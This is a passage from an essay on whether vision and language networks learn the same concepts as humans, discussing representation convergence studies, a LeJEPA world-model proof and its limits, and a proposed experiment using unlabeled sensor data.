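Finding that two networks place the same objects close together is useful but limited evidence that they share concepts. Both could place roses next to tulips while only one groups cauliflower with them. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) makes a somewhat stronger case, since it reports that the structure shared by vision and language models reflects subtle distinctions in human judgments.

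A more direct test is to change a representation and see what the network does. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) identifies, for each word, the direction of change in a model's internal numbers that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. The directions from different models largely line up after a single rotation, fitted on only some of the words. The researchers then took a word's direction from a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to another model's representation of one region of a picture. That model, which handles both pictures and text, changed its answer about which object was in that region but not its answers about other regions.

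This is better evidence than a correlation because it shows that the second model uses the direction it shares with the first. It doesn't explain why the two models share that direction.

### Shared data and shared design

The rival explanation is that people chose what went into the training data. We photograph and write about cars because we care about them, and we usually put them in the middle of the frame. A vision network and a language model could then both learn "car" even if nothing apart from human interest singled cars out. More data from the internet wouldn't settle the question, because people chose what went into that too.

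The two explanations are hard to separate because they can both be true. A car's parts stay together when it moves, which is one reason people photograph and name cars rather than, say, the left half of one car and the right half of the next. A network could therefore learn the structure of the world from human data. But it could also learn categories that depend on a human point of view, such as "the mainland" or "contaminated", and it would learn both kinds in the same way.

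The design of the networks may also contribute to their similarity. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models and finds that untrained models are more alike than trained ones, with average similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612. Untrained models have learned nothing about the world, so a high score alone isn't evidence that two models have learned the same things about it. The trained models may still have learned something in common, because training may have removed similarity that came from their design while adding a smaller amount that came from the world. A single score can't separate the two.

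*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also warns that some of the apparent agreement may come from accidental correlations. Shuffling the captions helps address this concern but not the one about shared data, because people still wrote the correct captions by describing what they saw.

Even networks with the same data and design can differ. Of the 30 copies of CATS Net, 14 shared one main way of organizing their concepts, and the others fitted it less well. The 14 also matched the brain data better, as Huh and colleagues would predict, but all 30 copies started from features learned by training with human labels.

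### A proof that learning can recover the world

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, May 2026) proves that the LeJEPA training method must recover the world's latent variables under certain conditions. None of these conditions involves human labels, so the proof is relevant to Wentworth's side of the argument.

LeJEPA trains a network to give similar representations to two related observations, such as nearby frames of a video. This is close to the earlier rule for finding slowly changing properties, except that LeJEPA also requires the representations to follow a bell curve.

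The proof supposes that the world has latent variables, such as an object's position and brightness, and that some unknown process turns them into pictures. Each variable follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and is independent of the others. Between frames it changes from z to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is new random noise with the same distribution and ρ is the correlation between frames.

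If ρ is 0.9 and the network computes a number proportional to z, that number also has a correlation of 0.9 between frames. If the number depends on z only through its square, the correlation falls to 0.9², or 0.81. For numbers with a variance of 1, the average squared change is 2 × (1 − correlation), so it is 0.2 in the first case and 0.38 in the second. Higher powers change even more. Any nonlinearity in the relation between the world and the representation therefore makes the representation change faster, so training favors a representation proportional to z.

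However, the copy may be rotated. One of the network's numbers could be 0.6 × position + 0.8 × brightness, and another 0.8 × position − 0.6 × brightness. A researcher who knows about position and brightness can still separate them, because no information is lost. But the theorem does not guarantee that the network has separate concepts of position and brightness. Jenner and colleagues had a similar objection to natural latents, which can mix a gear's temperature with its speed.

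### What the proof leaves out

Klindt and colleagues also prove that, in the class of worlds they consider, only Gaussian latent variables come with this guarantee. That is a serious restriction for our question, because independent Gaussian variables each have a single hump and form no clusters, so a world built from them contains no kinds. The garden with two kinds of flower is not such a world, since its petal lengths form two humps and longer petals go with taller stems.

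They defend this by arguing that variables that matter for a task often combine many small influences, and such sums tend toward a bell curve. This is plausible for a flower's height or the temperature of a room, but much less so for whether something is a flower or how many flowers there are.

Objects cause other difficulties. The theorem assumes that the network uses exactly as many numbers as the world has latent variables, but flowers sprout and die, so the right number changes. The network also can't recover what the picture doesn't show, such as the position of a flower completely hidden behind a pot. Two flowers tied to the same stake move together, so their positions aren't independent.

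The researchers tested what happens when the assumptions fail, using pictures of a simulated robot arm with two joints. They scored how well the joint angles predicted the network's representation, with 1 being perfect. When the angles followed independent bell curves, the score reached 0.95. When the arm moved toward goals, it never exceeded 0.5. Predicting the angles from the representation worked better, with scores of about 0.8 for both joints in the best case. The goal-directed movements broke several assumptions at once, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most.

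Klindt and colleagues recommend training on movement that resembles a random walk. People instead point their eyes and cameras at what interests them, so even a network trained on unlabeled video of human life may be outside the conditions of the proof.

### Unusual flowers

Reading a network's concepts, or giving it a goal that mentions an object, requires matching something inside the network to a human concept. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* distinguishes this from the easier job of finding a simpler circuit that does the same thing as the network. It adds that a system pursuing human goals must aim at the things our concepts refer to, not just keep a separate record of what people mean by "flower".

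Suppose a direction inside a gardening robot's network matches our use of "flower" in 99.9% of photographs. If one photograph in 1,000 shows an unusual case, such as a plastic flower, a cut flower or a bulb in winter, the direction could still be wrong about every unusual case. A random sample of 1,000 photographs would have a 37% chance of including none of these cases.

Our two learners using Anderson's rule had the same problem. They gave different answers for an 8 cm petal, but we could test them on thousands of ordinary petals without noticing any difference.

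The problem gets worse when a machine acts on the concept. If we tell the robot to keep as many flowers in the garden as possible, and its concept includes plastic ones, it may fill the garden with plastic flowers, because they need no water. Plastic flowers were rare in the photographs, so the robot could agree with people about almost every photograph and still be wrong about many of the flowers in this garden.

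The translation theorem for natural latents doesn't remove this difficulty, because it applies only where the machine and the human make the same predictions, and they are most likely to disagree in unusual cases.

A better test would include unusual cases, such as a dividing plant, a flower taken apart, or new combinations of familiar concepts. It would also change the network's representation and check how that affects its behavior, as in the experiment that moved a word's direction from one model to another. Such a test would still cover only the cases we thought of.

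### Separating the world from human data

An experiment could separate the effects of shared world structure from those of shared human data by training networks on recordings that people did not frame, select or describe. For example, cameras could move at random through gardens, streets and warehouses. Some networks would learn from these videos and others from depth sensors or touch. They would have different designs and training methods, and none would use labels or captions, or features from networks trained with them. Other networks with the same designs would learn from ordinary photographs and captions of the same places.

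The researchers would then match the networks' concepts with one another and with people's, without using names. They would repeat the comparison with untrained networks to measure how much agreement comes from design alone. The possible results would have different implications:

- If the networks without human data agreed with one another and with people, the world would be the best explanation.
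- If they agreed with one another but not with people, Wentworth's convergence claim would survive, but his claim that these are the abstractions people use would be in trouble.
- If they agreed only when they had the same sensors or design, neither claim would have much support.
- If only the networks trained on photographs and captions agreed with people, human data would be the likely source of that agreement.

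People would still choose the places and sensors, and an ordinary camera records roughly the light that people can see. Using several sensors would make the data less dependent on us, but not completely independent.

The most informative objects would be those for which the two explanations make different predictions. For example, a vase could be glued to a shelf so that they always move together, though people would still call them a vase and a shelf. A network that learned from movement alone should treat them as one object, while a network trained on captions should treat them as two. Researchers could then break the glue and test whether the first network begins to separate them.
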